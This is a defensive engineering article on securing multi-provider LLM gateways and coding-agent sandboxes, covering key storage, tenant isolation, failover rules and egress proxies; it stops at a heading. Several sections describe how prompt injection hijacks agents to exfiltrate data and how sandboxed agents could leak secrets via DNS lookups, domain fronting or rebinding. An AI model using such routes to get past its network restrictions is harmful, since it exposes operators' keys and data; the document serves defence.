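# Securing LLM calls across several providers: isolation, network restrictions and encrypted API keys

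## How a model call travels and what an attacker can take from it

Most organisations rent large language models (LLMs) instead of running their own. Their software sends text over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which returns text and charges by volume. The provider issues each customer a provider key, a secret string sent with every call, so that it knows whom to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can usually run models at the customer's expense.

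Organisations that use several providers often run their own server, called a gateway, between their applications and the providers. Applications send their calls to the gateway, which attaches the right provider key and forwards each call. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, is present in about a third of the cloud environments on which the security company Wiz has data. A gateway can hold the keys for every provider and process every prompt, so a break-in there does more damage than a break-in at any one application that uses it. To limit the damage, organisations can separate providers and teams from one another, restrict network connections, and encrypt the provider keys while controlling who can use them.

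### One request, there and back

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files and run commands on a developer's machine. When a developer asks the agent to repair a failing build, it sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns text or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as a shell command to run. The agent executes the command, includes the output in its next request, and repeats the process. After ten turns, that request may contain source files, error logs and any passwords in them.

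The agent needs a credential to reach the gateway. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes the developer credential, which the gateway issues to each person, from the provider credential, which the gateway holds and uses for all forwarded traffic. Most products call the developer credential a virtual key, a substitute that works only at the gateway and can carry limits on team, model or budget. It is stored in an environment variable or a settings file, or Claude Code runs a helper command to fetch it, for instance from a vault. Most programs that run under the developer's account, including commands the agent starts, can read a key stored in a variable or a file. The gateway in Redpanda's *How AI Gateway Works* uses short-lived access tokens, which makes a stolen copy less useful.

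The request leaves the machine under transport-layer security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses, which covers one hop. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway ends the client's TLS session and opens a second one to the provider, so that the whole exchange is readable inside the gateway between the two sessions. This is normal for a server that has to swap credentials and count usage. Encryption can also end earlier. In a deployment that Intel documents, TLS stops at a load balancer in front of LiteLLM, before anything has checked the virtual key, so the request is readable there too.

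LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* gives the order of events inside the gateway. The software looks up the virtual key, first in a cache and then in a database, and checks that it is valid and under budget. It applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. A routing component then picks a destination, and other code translates the request into that provider's format and replaces the virtual key with the provider key. An attacker who intercepted the request before this replacement would get a key that is useless outside the gateway, but one who intercepted it afterward would get the key that the provider uses for billing.

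According to the same LiteLLM page, if a prompt contains the web address of an image and the chosen provider does not accept addresses, the gateway downloads the image itself. A caller can therefore make the gateway connect to an address the caller supplies. If the gateway does not restrict these addresses, an attacker may be able to point it at internal machines that are unreachable from outside. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery.

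The provider's answer comes back over the same two hops, and the gateway can read it again. The agent runs the tool call it receives but cannot tell whether it is the one the model produced. No provider enforces a cryptographic check between client and model that would let the agent verify this (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026, *Your Agent Is Mine*).

Copies of the prompt and response remain after the answer has gone out. LiteLLM's *Logging* lists more than a dozen destinations for inputs and outputs, including Datadog, Langfuse and cloud storage buckets. An administrator has to switch on the setting that removes messages and responses from these logs and keeps only metadata such as cost. Another setting adds the complete outgoing request to the log entry for all traffic. Content filters can create a further copy. For most provider types, Redpanda's gateway sends the prompt and response text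 to an Amazon service for checking, even when the model itself runs inside the customer's own network. Even if TLS protects a prompt on every hop, the prompt can end up readable on the developer's machine, at the load balancer, in the gateway, at the provider, in a logging service and in a filtering service.

Claude Code sends version checks and other background requests directly to Anthropic and to third parties such as GitHub, bypassing the gateway. Monitoring the gateway therefore misses some of the traffic that leaves the machine. An administrator can turn off most of these requests.

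### Choosing an account and choosing a model

People use "routing" for two jobs. Xie and colleagues reserve it for brokering, in which the gateway receives a request for a given model and chooses which provider account will carry it, perhaps because another account has reached its rate limit. The other job is choosing which model should answer, for example by sending easy questions to a cheaper one. Brokering determines whose API key is charged and which company receives the prompt. Automatic model choice adds a different exposure, because the choice can depend on the prompt, which gives whoever writes the prompt some influence over where it goes.

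With Claude Code, the developer picks the model and the gateway decides where the request travels, although Anthropic's gateway can limit each group of users to a list of permitted models. Failover, the automatic switch to another model or provider when a call fails, can change both the model and the destination. In LiteLLM, a retry stays within a group of deployments that share one model name, while a fallback moves to the next group on a configured list. That group may be a different model at a different company. An outage can therefore change who receives a prompt without anyone making that decision at the time.

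### Why organisations accept the concentration

The reasons to use a gateway are largely operational. *What is an AI gateway?*, a guide by Langfuse, which offers one, lists the usual reasons: a single interface to many providers, failover during outages, budgets per team, and central storage of provider keys. It also advises a single team with one provider and moderate volume not to use one, since a gateway is another system to run and can itself fail. Features differ a good deal between products. Redpanda's gateway, for instance, has budgets and central keys but no failover.

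Keeping provider keys in a central gateway can also improve security. Suppose twenty services each call three providers. Without a gateway, a provider key can leak from up to sixty places, and when an employee leaves, somebody has to work out which keys that person had copied. With a gateway, the three provider keys are in one place, and each service has a virtual key that an administrator can cancel separately. But the gateway is a far more valuable target than any one service, because a break-in there exposes all the keys and everybody's prompts, whereas a break-in at a service without a gateway exposes at most three keys and that service's prompts. Whether the gateway is worth this risk depends on how well the organisation defends it. After investigating intrusions into a gateway and two other AI systems, Microsoft advises customers to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", the category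 for systems whose loss endangers everything else.

### What there is to take

Provider keys are most attackers' first target. A gateway may store them in its configuration, its process environment or a database, and Microsoft found that one intruder had searched both the environment and the database. The same database can also hold virtual keys, which a thief can use as long as the gateway is reachable and accepts them.

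An attacker who steals a provider key can spend the second asset, the budget. LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run models at the owner's expense. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on the company's incident-response work, describes underground markets for such credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of those cases passed $100,000 in a single day, and *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the upper end at a million dollars. These cases were bad enough to bring in investigators, so they are weak evidence of what a typical theft costs.

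Prompts and outputs can expose the source code, contracts and customer records that employees and agents put into them. With tool calls, alteration is a greater danger than disclosure. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's responses may contain file edits, shell commands and changes to software dependencies, so an intermediary that rewrites them can change the code repository as well as the displayed text. A command that the agent runs on a developer's machine has the developer's permissions.

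The last asset is the gateway machine's cloud credentials, which are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with models. A gateway usually runs on a rented cloud machine that has its own identity, with rights to storage, databases or other services. The cloud platform issues credentials for that identity through the metadata service, which is available at an internal address. Shriki investigated whether an attacker could do more than run up a bill, and showed that control of a LiteLLM server could lead to theft of these credentials and, from there, access to the wider environment.

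### Who might take it

The attack surface of a system is the set of points where somebody can feed it input or draw data out of it, such as open ports, login pages, installed packages and documents that an agent reads. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. A company can shrink one without changing the other. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reconstructs an attack with a large blast radius. LiteLLM's maintainers failed to revoke a single key in May 2026, and in October an intruder used it to gain owner-level access to all their code repositories and then publish a malicious release.

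An outside attacker starts with no access and scans the internet for reachable, poorly secured gateways. This search no longer needs much human labour. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report very rapid growth in successful attacks by AI agents. By the end of October, their team at Wiz had linked nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms to this trend.

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It lets the attacker act through an agent that already has a valid virtual key, without having to steal one. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) distinguishes these external attackers, who manipulate what the agent reads, from malicious users who type harmful requests themselves. In a prompt injection attack the user is honest, and the request comes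 from the right machine with the right key, so a login check at the gateway doesn't stop it.

Once a developer or server installs a malicious software package, the package's code runs with the rights of the program that loads it. In a gateway, those rights may include reading the provider keys.

Some organisations and many individual developers buy model access through a third-party router, a gateway run by an outside party, often a reseller. A dishonest operator doesn't need to break in, because the calls already pass through its gateway. Crosley notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the client configures only the first hop. That router may pass the call to others that the customer has never heard of.

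Insiders have some legitimate access, though not necessarily an administrator's. Crosley cites a LiteLLM flaw that let any authenticated user make the gateway send out its provider keys. Malicious insiders increasingly use ordinary cloud storage to take data out, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), and that traffic can look like normal work.

### Matching protections to attackers

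| Protection | What it changes | Attackers it should stop or contain |
|---|---|---|
| Separating providers and teams | Each team has its own keys and budget, and sometimes its own gateway | An outsider, insider or prompt-injected agent with one team's credential |
| Restricting network connections | Management pages are off the public internet; agents and gateways can connect only to approved destinations | An outsider who scans; a prompt-injected agent or malicious package that tries to send data out |
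| Encrypting provider keys and controlling their use | A copied database is useless without a separate key service; agents work without holding the provider key | An outsider or insider who copies stored data; a prompt-injected agent or malicious package on a developer's machine |

The table leaves out the dishonest operator because that operator would run all three protections. To guard against one, a customer needs a check that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, such as proof from the hardware of which program is handling the traffic. Encrypting the stored provider key, however well, also doesn't stop malicious code inside a running gateway from taking it, because an ordinary gateway must have the key in readable form when it sends a request.

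Evidence about these protections comes from several sources. An internet scan can count the gateways open on a given day, but not how many of them attackers have stolen from. Honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, show what intruders do and how fast. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small set of decoys planted with canary credentials, fake secrets that raise an alarm when used. A thief tried them on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of taking them. Incident reports by victims and security vendors are the only source on losses at real organisations, and they seldom cover attacks that a defence stopped. Researchers can detect tampering by buying access from third-party routers, but they may miss a router that misbehaves only under certain conditions. Controlled experiments come closest to measuring how well a protection works, because researchers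 can run the same attack with and without it, but the results hold only for the attacks tried.

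## Design: separating providers, teams and fallback routes

An organisation that keeps its keys, budgets and prompts in one gateway can still divide them up. It can set boundaries in its provider accounts and in the gateway's software, storage and administration. Anything the two sides of a boundary still share weakens that boundary. For example, if two teams have separate virtual keys but share a database, an intruder who copies the database gets both teams' records.

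### Accounts and keys at the provider

The large providers let a customer split one account into parts. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, an organisation can have up to 1,000 workspaces, each with its own members, keys, rate limits and monthly spending cap. OpenAI calls the equivalent a project and advises customers to keep staging, where staff test software before release, in a different project from production. Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running models from several companies, also offers projects with their own access policies, so a customer doesn't need a separate cloud account for each workload.

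A project spending cap set at the provider still applies when a thief copies the provider key and calls the provider directly, which bypasses the gateway and the budgets it enforces on virtual keys. This only works if the cap stops traffic. OpenAI warns that spending alerts alone don't stop requests, and that hard enforcement can also block legitimate ones.

The separation between teams also depends on the type of key. Some Anthropic keys work in only one workspace. Others act for a user or a service account and can reach any workspace that account may use, with a header in each request specifying which one. One such key is convenient for a gateway that serves many teams, but anyone who steals it can reach all of those workspaces. Administrators of an Anthropic organisation automatically have full control over all its workspaces, so a stolen administrator account also breaks the separation.

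On Azure OpenAI Service, access rights apply to a whole instance (one customer-created copy of the service), not to the individual models deployed in it. Two teams that use different models in one instance therefore can't have different rights to it. A gateway can emulate per-model rights, but Microsoft suggests separate instances when clients need their own keys.

If each of four teams has its own key for each of three providers, the organisation needs twelve provider keys. A gateway can instead hold three, one per provider, and give each team a virtual key. The organisation can still cut off a single team at the gateway, but a stolen provider key exposes the budget of all four teams, and replacing it can interrupt all four. With twelve keys, the organisation can revoke one team's access to one provider without affecting the other teams.

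### Processes, caches, logs and databases

The simplest gateways have no internal boundaries. *Deploy an LLM Gateway with LiteLLM*, a guide by the hosting company Railway, puts the OpenAI and Anthropic keys and the gateway's master key in the environment of one process. The master key carries administrator rights, and the guide's sample application uses it for ordinary model calls, so anyone who can read that application's settings can administer the gateway. The guide does keep the gateway off the public internet, which rules out the easiest attacks.

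A stricter design runs each provider's adapter, the code that translates a request and attaches the key, in its own process or container (a packaged program that runs apart from others on the same machine). The OpenAI adapter then holds only OpenAI keys, so a flaw in the code that reads Google's responses doesn't expose them. An intruder can still move between containers on one machine by exploiting a flaw in the operating-system kernel they share. The component that chooses the adapter needs no provider key, but it still reads every prompt.

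Shared storage can undo this separation. AWS's *Streamline AI operations with the Multi-Provider Generative AI Gateway reference architecture* (November 2025) describes a LiteLLM deployment for several teams and providers, with budgets and access rights for each team. In the step-by-step version, all tenants (the teams or customers whose data should stay apart) share a gateway, a cache, a database of virtual keys, a secrets store for the external providers' keys and a storage bucket for logs. Only rules in the software separate the tenants. Anyone who gained read access to the bucket could see every team's log entries, including prompts if the gateway records them. AWS tells customers to do further security testing before putting the design into production.

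A gateway's response cache returns a stored answer when the same request comes in again. If two teams share the cache, one can receive an answer generated for the other. Including the team's identity in the cache lookup prevents this, and giving each team a separate cache keeps their answers apart even if the lookup has a bug. Providers also keep prompt caches, which store the processed opening of a prompt so that repeats are cheaper and faster. The difference in speed can reveal that somebody else sent the same text, and researchers have tested this leak. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Workspaces* stated that prompt caches were isolated per workspace on Anthropic's own service but per organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A customer who relied on workspaces to separate teams' caches would have had to check which cloud handled the call.

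LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* lists a separate log destination for each team and the option to turn logging off for one team. In LiteLLM's standard setup for several regions, all gateways share one database and one master key. Its *High Availability Control Plane*, a paid feature still in beta, instead gives each gateway its own database, cache store, master key, users and budgets. LiteLLM promotes this mainly as protection against outages and misconfiguration, but it also limits what a theft exposes, since a copied database holds only one gateway's records.

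### Administration apart from model traffic

Any application that uses a gateway must be able to reach it. If the same server also creates keys and changes settings, the applications can reach those functions too, and only a login check protects them.

*Announcing Componentized Deployments* (Kortam, 2026) gives an operational reason to separate model traffic from management work. A customer's dashboard requested two years of usage figures from LiteLLM, and the calculation, which covered users, keys and models, ran in the same process as the model traffic. While it ran, the process couldn't answer health checks, so the system that supervises containers shut it down, ending the model calls it was serving. LiteLLM's experimental fix runs model traffic, management and the dashboard as three services that start, fail and scale independently.

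The same split helps against attackers. LiteLLM's *Control Plane for Multi-region Architecture (Enterprise)* explains how to turn off the management functions on servers that handle model calls, and the model functions on the administration server. The organisation can then let only administrators reach the administration server. But in the documented configuration, both kinds of server hold the same master key and the same database address and password. An intruder on a model-serving machine can't manage keys through that machine but has the credentials to manage them elsewhere.

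### What one break-in reaches: a worked example

In this example, an organisation has four teams (marketing, engineering, support and legal) and three providers (A, B and C), which makes twelve team-provider pairs. Reaching a pair means being able to read that team's traffic with that provider and spend the team's budget there. The example assumes that each gateway holds only the keys it needs and has an illustrative 5% chance of a break-in during a year, independently of the others.

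| Arrangement | Gateways | Pairs that one compromised gateway reaches | Chance of at least one break-in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared gateway | 1 | 12 | 5% |
| A gateway per provider | 3 | 4 | 14% |
| A gateway per team | 4 | 3 | 19% |
| A gateway per pair | 12 | 1 | 46% |

In every row, the number of gateways times the reach of each is twelve, so the expected number of compromised pairs is the same for all four arrangements: 12 × 0.05, or 0.6 a year. Under these assumptions, splitting a gateway makes incidents smaller but more frequent, and average losses stay the same. The chance of losing all twelve pairs in a year falls from 5% with a shared gateway to 1 in 8,000 with one per provider and 1 in 160,000 with one per team. For most organisations that is a good tradeoff, because they can recover far more easily from losing one team's prompts than from losing everyone's.

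A breach exposes different data depending on whether each provider or each team has its own gateway. An intruder in provider A's gateway sees part of every team's work, while an intruder in the legal team's gateway sees all of that team's work and nobody else's. The legal team's breach is usually easier to investigate and to explain to customers. A team's gateway can also switch between providers on its own, whereas a gateway that serves one provider needs another component in front of it to handle the switch.

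The numbers also hold only if each team's gateway has its own provider keys. If four gateways share the same three provider keys, an attacker who breaks into one gateway can't read the other teams' prompts but can run up charges on everyone's account at all three providers.

The weakest assumption is that the gateways are independent. If they all install the same malicious software package, the attacker reaches all twelve pairs, just as with a single gateway. This is realistic, because an intruder has already published a malicious LiteLLM release. Paying for the commercial edition wouldn't have provided independent software, because LiteLLM ships the paid and open-source editions as one image with one version number. Railway's sample configuration builds on whatever image is currently tagged "latest", so gateways rebuilt on the same day would all get the same release.

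Running different gateway products for different teams gives the strongest independence, but it is also the most work because somebody has to learn and patch each product. Staging updates takes less work. The operator pins each gateway to an exact version, updates one team's gateway first and waits before updating the others. If someone discovers during the wait that the release is malicious, the attacker has reached three pairs instead of twelve. LiteLLM normally supports its four most recent release lines, which allows time for such a delay, but it has paused that policy during a trial of long-term releases.

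When a new version fixes a known flaw, waiting leaves the gateways that are updated last open to attack. A sensible policy is to delay routine releases by days or weeks, but to move security fixes through the same stages within hours, after someone has checked what changed.

### Failover as a security decision

When a gateway sends a confidential contract to a backup provider, it discloses the contract to another company, possibly one with which the organisation has no agreement about storage or training. Public text doesn't carry this risk. Gateway vendors mostly present failover as a reliability feature, and AWS's post lists automatic switching to backup providers under resilience.

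Default settings often favour keeping the service up. By default, OpenRouter, a third-party router for many companies' models, turns on fallbacks and allows providers that may store data. If the customer excludes those providers and no others are available, the request fails with an error, according to OpenRouter's *DataCollection*. That is the right outcome for confidential data. A stricter setting limits model requests to providers that retain nothing, but OpenRouter notes that it doesn't cover plugins and tools such as web search, which can send parts of a prompt to other companies.

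A fallback can also change the model. Microsoft advises switching only between copies of the same model at the same version, because a change can cause unexpected behaviour in applications. A change can also weaken security. An agent keeps its permission to run commands when a weaker model takes over, and that model may follow an injected instruction that the usual one would not. An attacker may be able to cause the switch, for instance by using up a shared rate limit.

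Microsoft warns that a gateway that spreads calls across regions on different sides of a political boundary is unsuitable for data that must stay in one jurisdiction.

A model for a stricter rule comes from ordinary web services. NIST's *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025), by the US standards agency, describes policies that apply whoever is asking. Its example is payment-card data, which the system keeps away from any service that doesn't meet the card industry's security standard. Applied to models, the rule would be:

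*The gateway may send a call only to a destination that the organisation has cleared for the call's data class and approved for the task. If no such destination is available, the gateway refuses the call.*

The gateway picks a destination that is cleared for the call's data class, has a model approved for the task, and is currently working. If no destination meets all three conditions, the gateway returns an error. A destination is a specific model version in a specific account and region, since the same model can come with different storage terms in different places.

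| Data class | Cleared providers | If provider A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public text (marketing) | A, B, C | Use B or C |
| Source code (engineering) | A, B | Use B |
| Customer records and contracts (support, legal) | A | Refuse the call |

Attaching a data class to each team's virtual key is safer than having the gateway infer it from the prompt, because whoever writes the prompt can influence the result. It is also safer to let callers raise the class but never lower it, and to treat unlabelled calls as confidential. A coding agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so once the conversation includes a confidential file, every later request is confidential too, even if the latest question is harmless.

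The gateway also has to reapply the rule at every retry. The rule covers every other recipient of the text too, including content filters such as the Amazon service that checks text for Redpanda's gateway.

Routing rules set in an application can fail when another service chooses the provider. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, lets users list the providers they accept, but the list has no effect on calls through Nous's own portal, which decides routing centrally. Chained gateways cause a similar problem. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that Tangle, a small gateway vendor, bypasses LiteLLM for calls that must not be stored, because it can't control LiteLLM's internal fallback list. An organisation that runs one gateway behind another should therefore disable fallbacks in all but one of them, or give them all the same list of approved destinations.

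The rule reduces availability. If provider A is down for a day, support and legal have no model, and someone will want to add an exception. It is better to approve a second destination in advance, such as another instance of the same model in the same jurisdiction.

The rule also reduces the worked example from twelve pairs to seven, because support and legal may use only A, and engineering only A and B. The organisation doesn't need to issue the other five keys, so even an attacker who breaks into a single shared gateway can reach no more than those seven pairs.

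### Direct calls, one gateway or several

| | Direct calls | One shared gateway | A gateway per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the provider keys are | In each team's applications | In one gateway | In four gateways |
| Cutting off one team | At each provider it uses | Once, at the gateway | Once, at that team's gateway |
| Usage records | Separate at each provider | In one place | In four places, unless combined |
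| What an outage of one gateway stops | Nothing | Every team | One team |
| Pairs exposed by one compromised server | Up to 3 | 12 | 3 |

Direct calls look good in the last row, provided each team has its own keys. Microsoft points out in its guide to gateways that this often isn't so, because clients that can't use the identity system behind an Azure OpenAI instance have to share one key with full access. Direct calls suit an organisation with a few applications whose code it controls. Microsoft advises that a gateway may not be worth adding if changing the applications' settings is as easy as changing the gateway's routing.

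The argument for central control is strongest for agents. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* argues that when agents connect directly, each development team makes its own choices and nobody has a complete audit trail. A gateway's usage limits also still apply after an attacker takes over an agent, because they run outside the agent's code. When a key leaks or a flaw becomes public, responders have one server to patch, one place to revoke access and one set of logs to search.

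However, a gateway also adds to the attack surface, according to the gateway guide. Even if it lets the organisation take the model service off the public internet, the gateway becomes the new way in. Microsoft tells customers not to build one if they would then be unable to protect their users' data. NIST adds that an attacker already inside the network may be able to bypass a central gateway and all its checks unless the services behind it refuse traffic from anywhere else.

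These are engineering judgements, and none of this guidance includes a comparison of how often attackers broke into each arrangement. The benefits of centralising come mostly from having one team decide who may call which model, which key to cancel and which version to run, while the danger comes mostly from putting all the keys and prompts on one machine. An organisation can therefore centralise the decisions and still spread out the keys. NIST describes such an arrangement, in which a central team sets the policy and a separate gateway beside each application enforces it.

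LiteLLM's *Global Control Plane* is a commercial product that manages several gateways from one server. Each gateway keeps its own database, provider credentials and master key, and applications send model calls straight to it. The management server reads and changes gateway settings and collects usage figures, but it never handles model calls, and the gateways keep working if it goes down. However, it obtains credentials for every gateway, so an intruder on the server could alter keys and budgets across all of them. LiteLLM can restrict each operator to named gateways, but this limits the harm from a stolen operator account more than from a compromised management server. Applications don't need to reach the management server, so the better defence is to block access to it for nearly everyone.

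NIST finds that giving each application its own gateway places the heaviest burden on application teams and makes it harder to verify that every gateway enforces the policy. If four teams patched less carefully than one specialist group would, and the yearly chance of a break-in at each gateway doubled to 10%, the expected loss in the twelve-pair example would rise from 0.6 pairs to 1.2. The chance of losing all twelve at once would still be only 1 in 10,000.

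A smaller organisation can get much of the benefit by separating only its most sensitive work. It could run one gateway for support and legal, which would handle two of the seven permitted pairs, and another for engineering and marketing, which would handle the other five. An intruder who broke into the engineering and marketing gateway would find no contracts or customer records there, and the organisation would have only two servers to patch.

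## Design: restricting where agents and gateways can connect

Separate gateways limit what an intruder can read, but not where the intruder can send it. A coding agent usually runs on a machine that can connect to any address on the internet. Egress is the traffic that leaves a machine or private network, and egress control limits where that traffic can go. A hijacked agent can leak a secret only if it can both read it and send it somewhere the attacker can collect it. Preventing the agent from sending the secret there protects it even when the attacker fully controls what the agent tries to do.

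### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Models follow instructions they find in documents and can't reliably tell these from their operator's instructions, because all the text reaches the model as a single sequence. An attacker who gets text in front of an agent with all three capabilities can therefore use the agent to steal data. GitHub's connector for agents had all three in one tool. It could read private repositories, read public issues (which anyone can file), and publish what it found in a pull request.

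A coding agent can't easily give up the first two capabilities, since it has to read private code and will eventually read an issue, a web page or a package's documentation. That leaves the third, sending data out, as the one to restrict. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, and notes that vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route by which data left.

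The alternative is to filter out malicious instructions. Vendors often claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A network rule that blocks a connection does so regardless of how the attacker words the instruction.

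Egress control does not fully remove Willison's third capability, external communication, because an agent can still send email through a tool or show the user a link to click. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent with no network access can still delete files, or plant code that a developer later runs on an unrestricted machine. Anthropic advises restricting file and network access together, because a hijacked agent that can write files anywhere may be able to regain network access.

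### Closing the network and adding one way out

The usual design starts by blocking all traffic. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs each command in a separate network namespace, which has its own network connections and no link to the outside. For agents on cloud machines, Anthropic recommends a private subnet with no internet gateway and firewall rules that allow connections only to a proxy. Blocking only known bad sites would fail quickly because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

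The operator then forces all outgoing traffic through an egress proxy, a server that allows connections only to destinations on an allowlist. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, as it does in Anthropic's design, because otherwise a hijacked agent could change the allowlist or stop the proxy.

Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, but some ignore them, including plain SSH, most database drivers and, by default, the built-in fetch function in Node.js. These programs fail to connect from a closed sandbox, but on a machine with an open network they bypass the proxy. Setting the variables without closing the network therefore restricts only the programs that use them. An operator who needs the other programs to work can redirect their traffic to the proxy at the network level.

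### Controlling name lookups

Connecting to a named site requires looking up its numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), and that lookup can itself carry data out. A domain's owner can run the server that answers for it and read every name that reaches that server. A name can have up to 253 characters, enough for many provider keys, so a machine with no web access can still leak keys if it can look up any name.

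The remedy is to give the sandbox no DNS lookup service of its own. The program passes the site's name to the proxy, which checks it against the allowlist and only then looks it up. Cloud firewalls may not block DNS lookups. AWS security groups, one of the firewalls Anthropic names for blocking outbound traffic, don't filter lookups sent to Amazon's own DNS servers, so an operator on AWS needs a separate DNS rule.

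DNS rebinding can also defeat a proxy that looks up names. The attacker's domain resolves to a public address when the proxy checks it, then to an internal address when the proxy connects. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, blocks names that resolve to non-public addresses, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this check only reduces the risk. To eliminate it, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address that passed the check. The risk is greatest with broad rules, because if the rules allow only exact names, the attacker would need to control one of the permitted domains.

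### Checking the destination

The simplest check compares the numeric address with a list, and it often fails for model providers. rig-research's *Pitfall* (2026), an engineering note from a small team, describes a network rule that allowed only the address range Anthropic had published. The rule looked valid but blocked every call, because calls to Anthropic went to changing addresses that belonged to Cloudflare, a delivery network shared by many sites. Allowing Cloudflare's addresses instead would have also allowed connections to other sites behind that network.

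Checking by name avoids this problem. The proxy compares the hostname that the program requests with the allowlist, without decrypting the traffic. But it has to rely on the name the program gives. In domain fronting, a program requests a permitted site and then names a different one inside the encrypted connection. This works if the same content delivery network serves both sites and doesn't compare the two names. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to get past the sandbox's proxy this way.

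A proxy that decrypts traffic can also check the path, the part of a web address after the hostname, and restrict the type of request. To make this possible, the operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy as the other end of the connection, and the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the site. In GitHub's rules for its Copilot cloud agent, a rule for a domain permits everything on it and its subdomains, while a rule for a full web address permits only that path and anything below it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for the cloud version of Codex that permits only the request types normally used to read data. This stops ordinary uploads, but a program can still send out a short secret by putting it in the address it asks to read.

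Decryption also lets the proxy control whose account a request uses. A company can have its proxy add a header with its organisation's identifier to every request to Anthropic, so that Anthropic can refuse accounts outside the organisation. The proxy must overwrite any such header already on the request, since a hijacked agent could otherwise supply its own. OpenAI has a similar header for ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces. The check works only if the site supports it, and most sites have nothing like it. Decryption also makes every password and document that passes through readable in the proxy, which therefore needs as much protection as a gateway.

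### Private addresses and the metadata service

A proxy can often reach internal machines that the agent shouldn't. One of the most valuable targets is the metadata service, which issues the machine's cloud credentials and is usually at 169.254.169.254 on the large clouds.

The proxy should therefore refuse these addresses even when a permitted name resolves to them. Claude Code's proxy has done so since version 2.1.284. It refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the metadata service's, but allows permitted names that resolve to the company's private network. Anthropic notes that the check doesn't apply when traffic continues through a corporate proxy, because that proxy looks up the name. In that case, the corporate proxy needs the same rule. Codex is stricter and by default also refuses names that resolve to private networks.

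An agent with a direct route to the metadata service can reach it even if the proxy blocks the service's address. AWS security groups don't filter this traffic either, so the operator has to block it on the machine or turn the service off.

### Recording refusals

With a short allowlist, a refused connection is a useful warning because the agent was not expected to make it. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request or a comment, giving the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Codex can export the proxy's decisions along with user prompts and tool results. OpenAI recommends this because ordinary security logs show that a program tried to connect but not why. Many refusals will be harmless, such as when a package tries to download an extra file. Theft through a permitted site will not appear in a log of refusals, so the operator should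 also record permitted connections.

| Layer | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network | Whether traffic goes through the proxy | Misuse of destinations the proxy permits |
| Lookup control | The name a program looks up | Connections made directly to a numeric address |
| Address rule | The machine at the other end | Which of several sites on a shared address receives the data |
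| Name rule | The site the program asks for | The path, account and contents, and a different site named inside the encryption |
| Path rule, after decryption | The page and type of request | Data hidden in a permitted request |
| Account rule, after decryption | The account that the request uses | Data that others can read in a permitted account |

### The gateway's own connections

A gateway needs its own allowlist, which can be short because a gateway, unlike a coding agent, has no reason to visit unfamiliar sites. It only needs to reach the configured providers, its database and perhaps a logging or filtering service. Operators can easily overlook its outgoing traffic. The setup in Railway's guide, for example, gives the gateway no public address but doesn't limit where it can connect.

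The allowlist can also enforce the routing rules. If support and legal have their own gateway and may use only provider A, the firewall around that gateway should permit A and refuse B and C. A mistake in the fallback settings then causes an error instead of sending a contract to the wrong company. The same firewall stops a malicious package in the gateway from sending the provider keys directly to the attacker's server. It doesn't stop the package from sending them to an attacker's account at provider A. Preventing that would require checking which account each request uses.

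User-supplied web addresses are harder to handle. A gateway that downloads images from addresses in prompts, as LiteLLM does for some providers, is exposed to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker chooses where a server connects. Letting callers change the address used to contact a provider creates the same risk, and the gateway may then send the provider key to the attacker's server. A forged request to the metadata service could return the kind of cloud credentials that Shriki showed an intruder could take from a LiteLLM server.

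The safest policy is to refuse such addresses and have applications send the image itself. If the gateway must download files, it should:

- accept only encrypted web addresses, and only from approved sites where that is practical;
- look up the name and refuse it if any of the results is a private, local or metadata address;
- connect to the address it has just checked, without a second lookup;
- repeat these checks for every redirect, since a harmless site can forward the request to an internal one;
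- send no provider key or other credential with the download.

Downloads are safer still in a separate process that holds no keys and has no route to the internal network, because a mistake in one of the checks then exposes much less.

A gateway that calls models through its cloud platform may need the metadata service to get its own credentials, so the operator can't always block that service. Amazon's newer version makes callers first obtain a session token, using a different type of request and a special header. An attacker who controls only the address the gateway downloads from can't do that, but one who runs code on the gateway can. The operator should therefore require the newer version and give the machine's identity as few rights as possible.

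### An allowlist for a coding agent

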